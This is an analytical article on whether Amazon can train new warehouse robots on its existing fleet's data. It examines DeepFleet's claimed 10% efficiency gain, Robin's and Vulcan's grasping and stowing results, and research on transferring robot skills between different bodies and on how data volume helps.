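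A system can also direct robots without forecasting their movements from old logs. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a model from MIT and the warehouse automation firm Symbotic that learned by trial and error in simulated warehouses. It assigns priorities to the robots, and a conventional planner works out their routes. In simulation, robots delivered about 25% more packages with this system than with the methods the researchers compared it to. The article calls the system "still far away from real-world deployment". Symbotic paid for the research.

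Amazon's own researchers have tried a simpler method that learns from current operations and needs no archive of past traffic. In some warehouses, shelf units stand in dense blocks, and robots have to move several to reach one at the back. They can carry the obstructing units to another block, which fills the lanes, or shuffle them within the block, which takes longer. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adjusts how robots choose between the two. The software slowly raises and lowers a setting, measures how output responds about four minutes later, and moves the setting in the direction that raised output. In simulation, output was 5.0% higher on average than with fixed settings carried over from a different floor or number of robots. When half the workstations closed partway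 through, the gain was 8.4%.

Direct planning may be getting more practical too. Khan (2026), in *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots*, describes an Amazon method that treats routing as a problem of moving material from many starting points to many destinations. According to the research paper, *Optimal and Scalable MAPF via Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport and Schrödinger Bridges*, the method first makes a rough estimate of where robots are likely to travel, then solves the exact problem only in the busiest corridors. Its solutions are within 10% of the best possible, and it can coordinate more than a thousand robots. If it also proves fast and reliable on working floors, a learned forecast will be less necessary.

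### Is the 10% improvement a measurement?

The figure most often cited for DeepFleet is a 10% improvement in travel time. Amazon wrote in its June 2025 launch statement that the model "will improve robot fleet travel efficiency by 10%". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported this as an estimate. By August, Amazon Science was writing that DeepFleet "can already" help assign tasks and route robots, raising efficiency by 10%. AWS also says DeepFleet already cuts travel time by 10%.

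But according to the Amazon Science article, the company would first use the models to predict congestion, and assigning robots to jobs was a longer-term goal. The research paper from the same month contains no routing trial and no 10% figure, and it describes warehouse applications as future work. Amazon hasn't explained how it got the number or what it compared DeepFleet with. The 10% also doesn't always refer to the same quantity, and a robot that makes 10% more trips per hour spends only 9.1% less time on each.

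The figure is therefore best read as a target or an internal estimate. Neither a trial nor a successor to the 2025 models appears to be public. A convincing trial would run the same floors with and without DeepFleet on alternating days and compare travel times at similar order volumes.

Cutting travel time by 10% would raise output by less than 10%, because robots also spend time loading, unloading and standing at workstations. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot spends 60 seconds of a 100-second job travelling. The cut saves 6 seconds, so the robot can do 100/94 as many jobs per hour, or about 6.4% more. If travel takes only 30% of the job, the gain is about 3.1%.

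Even this assumes that the robots limit the output. If the workers at the stations are already busy all the time, the robots will arrive sooner and wait longer, and the building will ship no more orders than before. Amazon could still benefit by doing the same work with about 6% fewer robots.

A 10% cut in travel time is plausible but would be hard to achieve. With travel at 60% of job time, Yu and Wolf's average gain of 4.4% in deliveries corresponds to about 7% less travel time. If robots lose 20% of their travel time to delays caused by other robots, the system has to eliminate half of that delay to reach 10%, unless it also shortens trips by giving jobs to nearer robots.

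### What a new robot can use

DeepFleet is most likely to help a new robot that does the same kind of work as the old ones. The robot-centric model describes surroundings relative to the robot, so an arrangement of lanes and robots has the same description anywhere in the building and in any orientation. Engineers can also add new kinds of objects to the description. This should help the model carry over to new buildings, as the researchers expect, but they gave no separate results for buildings that were new to the model. Tokekar and colleagues found that settings from one floor lower output when used on another, which is a reason to check each new site.

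Engineers could probably start from the existing model for a new vehicle that carries shelves along the same marked grid. If the vehicle accelerates or turns differently, they would need some records from it to correct the timing. The model would help less with a robot that can leave the grid, such as the new Proteus, because the training records describe movement only as steps between marked locations.

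A robotic arm can't learn grasping from DeepFleet, because its records represent loading as a single action in which a robot lifts a whole shelf unit from below or receives a package on its conveyor.

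## Training robotic arms on their own successes and failures

Amazon's robotic arms have produced many records of their own attempts to grasp items. Robin alone had made three billion picks by 2024, according to figures that Amazon gave the Associated Press and btw.media repeats. Amazon's researchers have published detailed studies of Robin and Vulcan, which learn from their own outcomes to very different degrees. A model trained on past picks chooses Robin's grasps. Vulcan is two machines, one that puts items into shelf units and one that takes them out. In early 2025, the second machine still chose its grasps by hand-written rules.

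### How Robin chooses a grasp

Packages reach the Robin arm in a pile on a conveyor belt, which stands still while the arm works. The arm's tool has eight suction cups that switch on separately, so the arm can pick up even a single box in many ways.

Amazon's engineers first wrote rules for choosing among possible picks. Taking the highest package first can fail because a package may have one corner on top of the pile and the rest buried. Taking the largest first fails when a small package is lying on it. A more careful rule used the overlaps between packages to find the unobstructed ones, took those first and broke ties by height. Within a package, it favoured picks near the centre with many active cups.

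The learned method, which Li and colleagues described in 2023, starts from a colour image and a depth image of the pile. A neural network outlines each visible package and labels its material. The software then places one or more candidate picks on each outline and calculates measurements for every candidate. The most informative measurements included the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how squarely the cups would meet the surface. Others describe the neighbouring packages, such as how many there are and which lie higher.

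A model turns these measurements into a probability of success. It consists of decision trees, each of which is a short series of yes-or-no questions (such as whether more than three cups are active) that ends in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones made on the recorded picks. The sum of the trees' numbers, *s*, gives the probability:

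*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A sum of 2.7 means a 94% chance of success, and another tree that subtracts 0.5 would lower the chance to 90%. Amazon averaged the results of five such models, each with 799 to 2,236 trees.

Next, the software ranks the packages by the score of their best pick, then ranks the picks within each package. If a box has picks scored 0.97 and 0.80 and an envelope has one scored 0.91, the order is 0.97, 0.80, 0.91, because both picks on the box come before the one on the envelope. Another program goes down the list until it finds a pick the arm can reach without hitting anything, and the arm carries out that pick. Calculating a collision-free path for every candidate would take too long, so a good ranking saves time as well as preventing failures.

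Decision trees are an old method, but they run fast enough to score many candidates, and engineers can see which measurement lowered a pick's score. Li and colleagues also tried a network that received only the picture around the target. It ranked a successful central pick above a failed one 57% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the trees. But the network had no information about the tool's angle or which cups were active, so the result is weak evidence about learning from images in general.

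### What the learned score changed

Amazon compared six ways of choosing picks across the working fleet, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The best hand-written rule succeeded 92.28% of the time and the best learned ranking 93.73%. The learned ranking had about 19% fewer failures, 72,789 compared with 89,378. If the same gain held for all 5 million packages that the Robin arms handled on their busiest days, it would prevent about 72,000 failures a day.

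Another variant kept the old order of packages and used the learned score only to break ties and to choose among the possible picks on each package. It reached 92.78%, achieving about a third of the full gain. The rest came from dropping the rule that unobstructed packages go first. Li and colleagues suggest that rules based on height favoured tall but unstable packages.

The absolute success rates are harder to interpret because settings differed between tests. In a smaller test of about 180,000 picks, the tie-breaking version raised success from 95.02% to 96.20%, while Li and colleagues report 98% for the same version over 200 million picks in production. Only comparisons within one test are very informative about the method.

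Ranking is limited to the existing candidates, and sometimes none of them is good. In 2025, Li and colleagues added a model that moves a candidate to a better spot. They took 1,000 picks that real arms had carried out and randomly shifted and turned each one on a computer, producing about 28,000 examples. The existing success model scored each pick before and after the change, and the new model learned to predict the movement from the worse version to the better one. After two or three rounds of corrections, cups that would have landed on a loose label, for example, sit on firmer material.

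This method is appealing because no arm had to try out the 28,000 variants, but the new model also fails to account for factors the old one missed, such as worn suction cups. With this method, Amazon's test stations had about 4,300 fewer missed picks per million. But the arm lifted several packages at once slightly more often, in 0.89% of picks instead of 0.84%, or about 500 more per million.

### Single items and Sparrow

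Sparrow handles goods before they are packed, so it deals with far more shapes and surfaces than Robin. 虎嗅网 explains that in the Sequoia storage system, workers take ordered items out of containers, and Sparrow then combines the leftover stock so that full containers go back to storage. Fortune (2024) reported that the arm can handle a selection of 200 million different products, but no success rate for Sparrow appears to be public.

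In the closest published study, Wang and colleagues trained a model for picking single items with several suction cups, but they did not name the arm. Their 275,000 labelled picks came from arms that followed an engineered strategy, so the old system in effect produced the training data for its replacement. At first, networks that worked from images again did worse than decision trees. Wang and colleagues then added a training stage in which the network learned to fill in missing patches in 343,000 warehouse images, a task that needs no record of whether a pick succeeded. After further training on the labelled picks, the network scored 90.6 out of 100 at ranking successes above failures, four or five points more than the trees. On packages, it scored 88.3 against 86.5. It also no longer needed the engineers' hand-made measurements.

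The study also provides rare evidence of how much a very large archive helps. Without any warehouse images in the gap-filling stage, the score was 84.4. It rose to 87.9 with 3,400 images, 90.1 with 86,000 and 90.6 with all 343,000. The first 3,400 images, which a company with a single warehouse could collect itself, added 3.5 points, while the last quarter of a million added about half a point. The number of labelled picks stayed the same throughout, so a larger archive of outcomes might help more. These scores measure predictions about recorded picks, and an arm that uses the model may not improve as much.

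### How Vulcan makes room for an item

Stowing an item, or putting it away, is hard in a different way, because the machine often has to make room first. Amazon's fabric shelf units hold mixed goods in compartments behind elastic bands, and workers stow items in them more than 14 billion times a year. Amazon says the Vulcan project began with the observation that workers need ladders to reach the upper compartments.

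*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a machine that uses specialised tools for different parts of the job. A hook pulls the bands aside. The main arm holds the new item between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts, and can slide a thin metal blade into the compartment to push the other goods to one side. The belts then feed the item into the gap.

A sensor at the base of the blade measures force in three directions and twisting about three axes. During a push, which the researchers call a sweep, the controller keeps the sideways force near a set value and updates its commands 500 times a second. When the goods stop moving, the blade's position shows how wide the gap is. If the gap is too narrow for the item, the arm returns the item to a storage rack in the station until there is a gap it fits.

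Each sweep therefore checks the estimate made from the camera images. Networks trained on simulated and hand-labelled images pick out the goods behind the bands, and software calculates how much room a sweep could make. These estimates were on average 36 millimetres too small, partly because an image doesn't show how far soft goods will compress. When the software could reuse a measurement from an earlier sweep in the same compartment, the average error fell almost to zero, although individual estimates still varied by about 34 millimetres. Hudson and colleagues also trained a model on the blade's measurements to predict the space directly from an image and the item descriptions. Its typical error was 25 millimetres instead of 40, but they had tested it only on recorded data.

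### Learning which risks to take

The stowing machine has up to 32 items in its rack and up to 52 compartments in front of it. It can insert an item directly into free space or sweep first, which is slower and fails more often. To compare the options, the planner estimates what each would do to the number of items stowed per unit of time:

*E* = *p* · (*N* + 1)/(*T* + *t₁*) + (1 − *p*) · *N*/(*T* + *t₀*)

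Here *N* is the number of items stowed so far, *T* is the time it took to stow them, and *p* is the chance that the next attempt will succeed. The attempt takes *t₁* if it succeeds and *t₀* if it fails.

For example, a machine that has stowed 100 items in 1,500 seconds is working at 240 an hour. A direct insertion with a 90% chance of success, lasting 11 seconds if it works and 18 if it doesn't, would bring the expected rate to 240.3. An average sweep, with a 67% chance of success and lasting 13.7 seconds if it works and 19.7 if it doesn't, would bring it to 239.1. That is barely better than sending the shelf unit away and waiting six seconds for the next one, which would bring it to 239.0. But a sweep with an 85% chance would give 239.7, and one with a 40% chance only 238.2, so the planner gains a lot if it can tell which sweeps are likely to succeed.

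The original planner ranked methods by their average success and applied fixed safety margins, which limited its performance. Hudson and colleagues replaced the averages with decision trees trained on the machine's own attempts. The trees predict how likely a method is to succeed with a particular item and compartment, and how long it will take. To explore, the machine relaxed its margins or chose a method at random in up to 5% of attempts.

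The researchers tested the learned planner at one station by assigning it at random to some of the arriving shelf units. The station stowed 326 items an hour with the learned planner and 307.6 with the old one. The paper gives the gain as about 7%, though these averages differ by 6%. The test covered only 227 shelf units with the learned planner and 695 with the old one, but the difference was larger than chance would normally produce. The old planner averaged only 224 items an hour in the warehouse in March 2025, so conditions affected the rate far more than the choice of planner did. The learned planner needs new records whenever engineers change how the machine moves.

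### Results of the stowing study

By the time of the paper, the machines had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts, all with the old planner:

| Method | Attempts | Item stowed | Item kept for another try | Item dropped or damaged, or other defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
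| Sweep | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All | about 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

A successful sweep takes only about three seconds longer than a direct insertion. But including the time spent on failed attempts, each item stowed by a sweep takes about 23 seconds, compared with 12 for a direct insertion.

The overall figure of 85.9% understates the share of items the machine eventually stows, because it can retry an item that stays in the gripper. If retries had the same chances as first attempts, about 95% of items would be stowed and 5% would end in a defect. The true share stowed is probably lower, since items that failed once tend to be difficult. The results also don't cover everything that arrives at the warehouse. Amazon designed the machine for 80% of the items there, and a worker removes unsuitable goods, such as liquids, before they reach it.

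Defects are the more serious problem. Items fell to the floor in 3.8% of attempts, often because they caught on a band that had not opened fully. A machine that stows 224 items an hour would drop about ten every hour. Damage was rare, at 0.24%, though Hudson and colleagues write that only very low levels are commercially acceptable.

Workers on the same floor averaged 243 items an hour, about 8% more than the machines, and the design target was 300. But one worker can supply three machines, so at the March rate, an hour of that worker's time would lead to 672 stowed items. That figure doesn't account for the time others spend picking up fallen goods and repairing equipment.

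### How Vulcan takes an item out

The picking machine has to find one product in a crowded compartment and remove it without taking its neighbours. Before the warehouse assigns the machine a request, cloud software examines photographs of the compartment taken by imaging towers elsewhere in the building. The software looks for obstructions and checks whether it can recognise the item, whether suction would hold it, and whether there is room to lift it over the compartment's front lip and past the metal frame.

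At the station, one arm hooks the bands aside while another carries the camera and a suction cup. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues trained a network on more than 200,000 hand-labelled images to outline the items and judge whether other items block them. Another network matches the outlines to reference photographs of the stock. The software then generates about 1,000 candidate picks for each object, discards those that risk a collision or contact with a neighbouring item, and scores the rest. This resembles Robin's procedure, but engineers wrote the scoring rules by hand. These rules favour picks near the middle of the item, with even contact around the suction cup.

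The camera tracks all the items in the compartment while the arm moves. If the suction pressure shows that the cup has lost its hold, the software finds a new grasp at the item's current position. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out, the arm pushes it back. These corrections raised the number of successful picks from 4,447 to 4,690 in 5,157 attempts, or from 86% to 91%.

The picking machine had learned to recognise and locate objects, but it had not learned from its own successes and failures which grasps work. Park and colleagues suggest that a learned score like Robin's could improve it. They have also tried policies that turn camera images directly into movements. After training in simulation, these did about as well on a real robot as the hand-written method. But when such a policy fails, it is hard to find out why, and engineers have to retrain it instead of correcting a rule.

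### Why 91% is not the completion rate

The success rate of 90.9% covers only the items that the machine tried to pick. From January to March 2025, the warehouse assigned it 6,561 requests, which ended as follows:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item picked successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Pick attempted but failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| No safe plan for the bands or the pick | 1,270 | 19.4% |
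| Bands did not open properly | 93 | 1.4% |
| System failure | 41 | 0.6% |

If the machine had attempted every request for which planning succeeded, it would have completed about 73% of all requests (80.6% × 90.9%). It actually completed 71.5%, because 134 more requests ended with a system failure or with bands that didn't open.

Even the 71.5% success rate applies only to requests that had passed the checks in the cloud. Amazon aimed for the machine to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If 80% passed the checks and the success rate stayed the same, the machine would complete about 57% of all requests. A robot can raise its success rate by attempting fewer requests. One that accepted only the easiest half and picked 99% of them would have a higher success rate than Vulcan but complete fewer requests.

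The completion rate also gives engineers a better idea of what to fix. If every attempted pick had succeeded, the machine would have completed 78.6% of requests. If it had found a plan for every request and kept its success rate of about 91%, it would have completed about 89%. The second figure is an upper limit because the requests without a plan were harder, but planning still offered more room for improvement than holding the items did. The most common obstacle was that no grasp was free of collisions, followed by other items lying on top of the target or in front of it.

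These results are more than a year and a half old and come from a single station that ran about six hours a day on weekdays. Current machines may well do better, but no later trial with this much detail appears to be public.

### What a failed pick costs

A missed package delays Robin relatively little if it stays on the belt, because the arm can try again within seconds. When planning failed during Vulcan's trial, the software released the shelf unit and reassigned the request, and a mobile robot had to carry the whole unit to a worker at another station. In its announcement for Europe, Amazon makes this handoff sound easier, saying that Vulcan can ask a human partner "to tag in".

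The picking machine left 285 of every 1,000 assigned requests to people. If each visit by a shelf unit served only one request, filling all 1,000 would take 1,285 visits. The real increase is smaller, because one visit can serve several requests and a worker may need the same shelf unit for another order anyway. But Park and colleagues warn that the additional trips could congest the floor, which would also delay unrelated orders.

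For this reason, the checks in the cloud are useful even though they don't let the machine pick anything new. Planning failed for more than 60% of requests before Amazon introduced them and for less than 20% afterwards. This prevented at least 400 fruitless visits per 1,000 requests, again assuming one request per visit. Stricter checks would prevent more, but they would also turn away items that the machine could have picked.

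Some failures take more of a worker's time than the original job would have. In about 160 cases, or 2.5% of requests, the machine took several items, took the wrong one, dropped the item outside its conveyor or damaged it. Suppose a worker needs 12 seconds for a normal pick and two minutes to sort out one of these mistakes. The machine would save an average of 8.6 seconds of work per request by completing 71.5% of them, but workers would spend an average of 3.0 seconds per request sorting out its mistakes. If each mistake took just under six minutes to sort out, the machine would save no working time.

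Stowing mistakes can also cause trouble later, because the stowing machine sometimes leaves an item sticking out of its compartment, and it may fall while a mobile robot is carrying the shelf unit. btw.media cites a 2019 MIT project with Amazon Robotics on such problems, including fallen products and disabled robots. To enter safely, employees may have to close off an area much larger than the obstruction, which can block important lanes and leave workstations idle.

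How much fallback matters also depends on which jobs the operator gives the machine. People stow small items quickly at a comfortable height but slow down when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if the machines filled only the top rows, workers would stow 4.5% more items per hour and would no longer need the ladders.

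## Reusing data on a robot of a different design

Robin's grasp-selection model scores possible picks for a tool with eight suction cups. If Amazon replaced the cups with two fingers, most of those scores would no longer apply, because a flat spot in the middle of a box is ideal for suction, while fingers need edges to close on. The photographs in the same records would still be useful, because the new tool would handle the same boxes. Whether Amazon can train new robots on the experience of its old ones, as described in Łysoń's headline, depends on how much of the recorded data remains useful when the robot's design changes.

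Researchers call a robot's physical form its embodiment. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey from a Japanese national research institute, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use "embodiment gap" to mean what separates a reusable model or dataset from a particular robot that can act on it. The survey argues that a success rate alone doesn't show how much work engineers did to close the gap. Two robots may both succeed 90% of the time, even if one took an afternoon to adjust and the other took six months.

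### What carries over

Generally, the closer information is to physical movement, the more it depends on the body of the robot that produced it. The table follows the survey's ordering, with warehouse work in mind.

| Part of the record | Use on a robot with another body | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps in a task | Usually carries over | Linking each step to a movement the new robot can make |
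| What an item is and where it lies | Mostly carries over | Measuring where the new cameras sit |
| How an item moves when pushed or lifted | Partly carries over | Finding a push or grip that suits the new tool |
| Path of the tool through space | Carries over if the new arm can follow it | Calculating the joint movements |
| Joint commands | Rarely carry over directly | Translating them, or recording new ones |
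| Grip force and suction pressure | Carry over only between similar tools | Trials on the new machine |

The same joint command moves the hands of different-sized arms by different distances. Turning the shoulder of an outstretched arm by 10 degrees moves the hand about 9 centimetres if the arm is half a metre long and about 17 if it is a metre long. A policy that copied the shorter arm's commands on the longer arm would overshoot every item. A change in camera position causes a similar error. If engineers mount the camera further left, every item appears further right in the picture, and a policy that learned to reach by position in the picture will miss.

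For the survey, three researchers independently sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains on a new robot. In the final sorting, no group fell into the category for safe stopping and recovery from failure. According to the survey, this suggests that researchers have neglected the subject, not that they have solved it. All three agreed on what a method shares between robots for 16 of the 21 groups, but on where the work remains for only 10, so even specialists find it hard to tell from a research paper how much adjustment a new robot will need.

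### Methods for bridging the difference

One remedy is to record actions in a form that several robots can follow, such as the movement of the tool ("5 centimetres forward, then close") instead of the joint angles. Each robot's controller then works out its own joint movements. A system called UMI needs no robot for the recording. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that people perform the task with a hand-held gripper, and different arms can then follow the gripper's path. But a shared format doesn't guarantee that the new arm can reach the spot or that its fingers will hold the item.

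The format in which skills are stored can determine whether anything transfers to a different robot. *BooST* (2026) trained a model on recordings from one make of arm and adapted it to another with five demonstrations for each of four tasks. Its method had the highest success rate of those compared on all four tasks. Methods that stored skills as joint speeds failed because the second arm took its commands as tool positions.

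Other researchers edit the camera images. Mirage, described in *Weights or Skills?* (2026), paints the old robot over the new one in the camera image while the new one is working, so that the policy gets images like those in its training data. *OXE-AugE* (2025) edits recordings before training. Its software cuts the robot out of a recording, fills in the background, replays the same path with a simulated robot of another make and pastes that robot into the scene. One recording can thus provide training data for several robots, although the edited images add no information about forces.

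The most common approach today is to pretrain a large model on recordings from many robots, so that it learns what the recordings have in common, and then adapt it to the new robot's body with a small amount of data from that robot.

DreamZero, the model that AWS and Telexistence adapted, belongs to a newer kind called world action models, which learn from video as well as from robot movements. In a typical design, the training penalty has two parts:

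*L* = *L*(video) + *λ* · *L*(action)

The first part measures the error in the predicted images, the second measures the error in the predicted movements, and *λ* sets their relative weight. A video of a person packing a box contains no robot commands, so engineers train the model on it using only the first part. Such videos may help a robot because a box tips over in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper pushes it. The model still needs some recordings with robot commands to learn how to produce the movements that tip the box.

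### What happened when researchers pooled their robots

In 2023, 21 research institutions combined sixty datasets into Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The researchers trained a policy on the pooled data and compared it with policies for single robots. According to *Physical AI*, the pooled policy beat the original method in four out of five cases at places with little data of their own. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the pooled policy did not beat a policy of the same design trained on that robot's data alone.

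A new Amazon robot starts with few records, so it resembles the cases where pooling helped. The old robots' records should matter less as the new robot collects its own.

The pool's variety was also a weakness. NVIDIA's researchers wrote in *GR00T N1* (2025) that differences in bodies, sensors and controls had left the field with an "archipelago of 'data islands'". One response was to train on more bodies. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single walking policy on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots that had not been in the training set. Amazon's fleet, by contrast, consists of very many copies of a few designs.

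The best evidence for transfer between robotic arms comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes models for other firms' robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 5 billion parameters trained on demonstrations from many robots, the robots' own attempts, videos of people and material from the web. Most of the company's recordings of laundry folding came from a pair of light arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of much longer and heavier industrial arms, for which the company had no folding data.

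For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the heavy arms through the same task, which they had also never tried on that machine. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the steps on average, against the model's 85.6%. Operators of the light arms had usually approached the cloth at a tilt, but the model gripped it from straight above, which suits the heavy arms better, so it was not simply replaying the old movements.

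This is an impressive result, but the model's training data already included other tasks on the same heavy arms, such as putting things into a backpack. The experiment therefore shows that a skill can move to a robot the model has some experience of controlling, which is easier than moving it to an unknown body. Ai and colleagues used joint commands because tool positions had brought no noticeable gain with their earlier models. That seems to conflict with *BooST*, though perhaps a large model trained on many bodies can learn the translation by itself.

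Success rates were also lower on unfamiliar work. They were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but 60–80% for new tasks, or for known tasks on a robot that had not done them. A warehouse could not run an arm at that level without people stepping in often, but 80% is a much better starting point for further training than zero.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model from November 2026, needs very few demonstrations of a new task. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks with one demonstration of each, and 95% with five. Without any demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. This is a lenient measure, because a robot with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

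Docca, writing for NVIDIA, also says that the model learns from human demonstrations and transfers skills between different bodies without robot demonstrations. But NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* says that a model still needs fine-tuning for a robot of a different form, and that transfer between very different bodies remains an open problem. It adds that 10 to 20 minutes of video can be enough to adapt a model to a new robot. If that holds for warehouse arms, recording data on a new body will cost little compared with building and testing it.

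### How much more hours of data help

A bigger archive is worth having only if models keep improving as it grows, and they do over the range that researchers have tested. In *UniWAM* (2026), the average share of a task that robots completed in unfamiliar situations rose from 0.35 after pretraining on 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 after 5,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the data added about 7 percentage points on average. Adding an equal amount of first-person video of people helped only from about 1,000 hours onward. The benefit then grew, possibly because a model needs a certain amount of data to learn what human hands and robot grippers have in common.

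Generalist, a Californian company, has worked with much more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes pretraining on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects. The company found that it could predict the error on a later task from the amount of pretraining data:

*L*(*D*) = (*D_c* / *D*)^*α*

Here *D* is the number of recorded movements, *L* is the error in predicting the next action, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *α* determines how much an archive of data reduces the error. Halving the error would take about ten times as much data if *α* were 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1. Under either value, each additional hour of data reduces the error by less than the one before.

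Lower prediction error does not always mean that a robot succeeds more often, as AWS and Telexistence found with their coloured blocks. Generalist therefore also tested its models on real robots, using evaluators who did not know which model they were judging. More pretraining raised the success rate. In one comparison, the models had only 5.6 hours of data for the task. General data reduced the need for task-specific data but did not replace it, since the best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of data for the task.

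By the time of Generalist's *GEN-1*, in 2026, the archive had grown to half a million hours, and the company reported that about one hour of robot data was enough for each new task. It conceded that the model does not solve every task and, as The Robot Report noted, that some uses need more than 99% success. At 99%, an arm that handles 300 items an hour would fail three times an hour.

Larger archives also need larger models. In Generalist's tests, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company also concluded that the quality and diversity of the data matter more than its volume. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reports the same from large experiments with demonstrations, in which new objects and surroundings often helped more than further recordings of the same conditions.

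This research is still young. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question", because good data are scarce. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that most studies have measured breadth, meaning how well a policy copes with new objects and places. A machine that pushes a book into a gap a few millimetres wider than the book also needs precision, which a scaling curve for breadth may not predict.

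### Learning from a robot's own work

The studies above mostly used data that people recorded specifically to train robots. Amazon's claimed advantage comes from data that its robots produce while working, which include clumsy attempts and failures that a policy should not copy.

To train *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence labelled each recording with how long it took and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake. The model learned how good and bad attempts differ, and when the engineers use it, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the method, they sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the labels, the model improved each time they added data, even though the added recordings were worse. Without the labels, adding data could make the model worse.

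The model also did better on every task in the comparison when its training data included attempts that earlier models had made during evaluation, and speed improved most. This is evidence that robots' own records can improve a later model. But some of those attempts came from specialised models that had practised a single task intensively, so part of the gain came from imitating better performers. Ordinary warehouse logs, by contrast, contain many attempts by older and less capable software.

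Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) describes training a robot first on demonstrations, then on a person's corrections and finally on its own attempts. One of the company's partners uses robots to fold laundry for paying customers, and remote specialists step in when a robot gets stuck. Physical Intelligence quotes the partner as saying it sees fewer interventions with the company's models. That comparison was between versions of the model, so it does not isolate the effect of data from the laundromats.

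No one knows how this kind of learning scales with the size of a fleet. *Teach and Grow* notes that existing scaling laws do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills. Estimating the value of a million robots would require a scaling law for this kind of learning.

### Blue Jay and the new Proteus

In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a robot with several arms that picked items, stowed them and consolidated stock at one station instead of three. Greenawalt wrote on Amazon's website that Blue Jay went from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for Robin, Cardinal or Sparrow. He credited digital twins (detailed simulations of a machine) combined with "the AI, data, and learned experiences of our current robot fleet".

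This is the closest Amazon has come to the headline's claim, and it concerns a robot with a different body from its predecessors. It is hard to test because Greenawalt gives several causes for the faster development without estimating how much each contributed. Engineers can also save a year by reusing a camera mount, a motor supplier or a safety procedure, none of which involves training a model. At the time, Amazon was testing Blue Jay at one site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, though that figure doesn't measure how often it succeeded.

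Four months later, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay. The company gave no reason, and it could have been unrelated to data, such as cost, maintenance or a change in planned building layouts. The withdrawal therefore isn't evidence that transfer failed, but it shows that quick development is a poor measure of whether a robot is worth keeping. Amazon says it still uses the underlying technology in its operations. If so, Blue Jay's records and software may yet help another machine, though outsiders can't check this without knowing which parts Amazon reused and where.

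Proteus is a simpler case because its job has changed more than its basic design. The current version moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms at 25 American sites and works only in dock areas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The version Amazon showed in June 2026 can work across the warehouse floor and take conversational instructions. Scott Dresser said a worker only has to name the job and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing". Amazon expects to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

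Records from the docks should help the new Proteus recognise carts, people and obstacles, and may help it judge braking distances if its weight and motors are similar to the old version's. They would help less in aisles where the old version never drove. The robot's most noticeable new feature, the ability to follow instructions, probably comes from elsewhere. A log shows that a robot took a cart to door six at 14:05, but not what a worker would have said to request it. Language models can already handle such requests, so Amazon would mainly need to connect one to the robot's list of possible jobs and check that it picks the right job.

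### Does the fleet give Amazon a lead?

The argument that a million robots put Amazon ahead holds only if the fleet produces a great deal of data, the data fits the new robot's task, more data improves the result, and rivals cannot get anything comparable.

Most of Amazon's million robots only carry things, but its few thousand arms are enough to produce plenty of data. Five thousand arms, working ten hours a day, would match Generalist's half a million hours in ten days, and the 5,000 hours in *UniWAM* in a single hour. It is unclear how much of this data Amazon keeps in usable form, but a company with this many arms could start keeping better records at any time, so the claim about volume holds at least for the future.

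A more serious question is whether the data suit the new robot's tasks. Robin's three billion picks are short suction lifts of closed packages, and they contain nothing about turning a key or folding a shirt. A developer of humanoid robots for hospitals would get little from them. But Amazon's next robot will most likely be another warehouse machine that handles the same goods, and the old photographs, weights and failed picks are close to ideal for it. The 2025 work on picking single items supports this, since unlabelled warehouse images alone improved the choice of grasps.

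Repetition limits the value of more data. The millionth lift of a brown box adds almost nothing, and in that same study most of the images in the archive improved the score very little. SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI's moment has arrived* (2026) reports that Config, the Korean data company, has more than 200,000 hours of robot actions and adds about 20,000 a month, yet still lacks variety. A change of lighting, table surface or object can require new recordings. AWS and Config used a generative model to re-render existing recordings with other lighting and surfaces, which raised success in unfamiliar conditions from 8.3% to 75% without any new robots.

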